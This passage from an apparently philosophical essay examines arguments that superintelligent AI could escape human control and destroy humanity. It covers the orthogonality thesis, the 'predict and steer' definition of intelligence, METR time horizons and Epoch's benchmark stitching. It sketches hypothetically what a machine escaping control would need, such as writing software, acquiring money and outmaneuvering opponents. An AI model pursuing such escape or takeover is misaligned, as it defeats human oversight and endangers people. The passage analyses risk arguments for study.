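2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
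3. So a superintelligent AI could have a goal that leads it to destroy humanity.

Müller and Cannon argue that premise 1 is about *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes thinking about whether a goal is worth pursuing. Premise 2 is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means the same thing in both, Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false.

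A defender can use the instrumental sense throughout. Bostrom, who named premise 2 the "orthogonality thesis", said that by "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. To support premise 1, the defender then has to show that a machine with only this skill could escape human control. The machine would probably need to write software, acquire money and anticipate its opponents' actions. None of these obviously requires it to question its goals, much as a general can win a war without asking whether it is just.

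Another reply is to accept the general sense but deny that thinking about goals improves them. A machine has to judge its goals by some standard, and if it uses the goals it already has, it will probably approve of them. Müller and Cannon could answer that people sometimes do give up a goal after thinking about it. Whether a machine would do the same depends on how it reasons, which a definition can't settle. Müller and Cannon also accept that an instrumentally intelligent machine could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

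A measure of intelligence wouldn't help either side much here, because a ranking is enough to make sense of the levels of intelligence in Premise 2.

### Steering in the definition

Müller and Cannon think that one of the premises uses too thin a notion of intelligence. The review in Reason complains that Yudkowsky and Soares put too much into theirs. We can set out the argument it attacks like this:

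1. Intelligence is the ability to predict and steer the world.
2. AI will become more intelligent than people.
3. So AI will steer the world better than people do.
4. It will steer towards something other than what people want, and remove whatever is in its way.

The reviewer objects that step 3 comes straight from the definition. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take but can't clear the traffic. The reviewer thinks language models also predict without steering.

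Including steering in the definition makes premise 2 harder to establish, though, because anyone who asserts it has to show that AI will be better than people at steering as well as at prediction. The definition therefore doesn't make the conclusion any easier to reach, and the reviewer's objection is better read as a demand for evidence about steering. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't object to a different word, since they invite readers to think of "artificial prediction and steering" instead.

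They also argue that good prediction takes steering, to run experiments and even to choose which thoughts to think and in what order. The reviewer replies that a weather model that can run experiments may forecast better than one that can't, but still won't control the weather.

This reply limits the argument, which gives us reason to expect some planning in a very good predictor but not plans for the whole world. Suppose an AI has to predict how two chemicals will react and can order laboratory tests. It has to steer the laboratory, but whether it steers anything else depends on what its training rewarded and what it has access to.

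Better evidence comes from how developers train AI. As Ord notes, much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces whatever a model did to reach a result that a computer can check. This trains models to steer, at least on the training tasks, which counts against the reviewer's claim that the parts of AI agents that set goals and make plans are conventional, hand-built software.

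The Reason review further objects that markets also predict and steer, and they have brought prosperity rather than catastrophe. This is a good objection to the claim that *everything* that predicts and steers is dangerous, but the argument is about machines that do both better than people and may not need people. The review also argues that complex systems are too unpredictable for any machine to control completely. But a machine only has to steer better than its opponents. The best chess programs beat every human player even though they can't calculate every line of play.

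### Time horizons and capability indices

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress without defining intelligence. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours. Someone who needed 80% reliability could trust it only with tasks of up to about an hour.

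In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Hours have a true zero, so "twice the time horizon" is meaningful, but it doesn't mean "twice as intelligent". Suppose a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. As its time horizon doubles from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises by less each time, from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%.

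Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model was perfectly reliable at this kind of task. It might still lack creativity, the ability to keep learning, or the ability to learn from a few examples.

Time horizons are most directly relevant to the premise that machines will match people at designing machines, because much of AI research is software work. They don't measure how much new research ability each round of AI research produces, which Yudkowsky's $k$ describes. They also provide no evidence about a model's goals, because a model with harmful goals could complete the same tasks.

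The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. In a simplified version, a model of ability $C$ gets a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-D)}}$$

on a benchmark of difficulty $D$. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on it, so its ability is 1, and model B scores 95%, so its ability is 3. B then scores 50% on a harder benchmark, whose difficulty must also be 3. Model C scores 73% on the harder benchmark, so its ability is 4. We can now compare A with C, although they never took the same test.

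Genewein and colleagues call this approach, known as benchmark stitching, a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities. It can help to rank models and detect a change in the pace of progress on the index's own scale. But it can't show whether progress is really linear or exponential. If we replace each ability with $e^C$ and each difficulty with $e^D$, the three models' abilities become about 2.7, 20 and 55, and a slightly different formula, $e^C/(e^C+e^D)$, predicts exactly the same benchmark scores.

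Genewein and colleagues also describe a measure that avoids this choice. It counts the computing operations needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. The number needed to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition system from 2012, has fallen by about a factor of three each year. That ratio doesn't depend on how we scale the benchmark, so the measure suits the economic models in which $A$ is efficiency. But it covers only levels of performance that some machine has already reached, and step 5 of Good's argument is about levels that no machine has reached.
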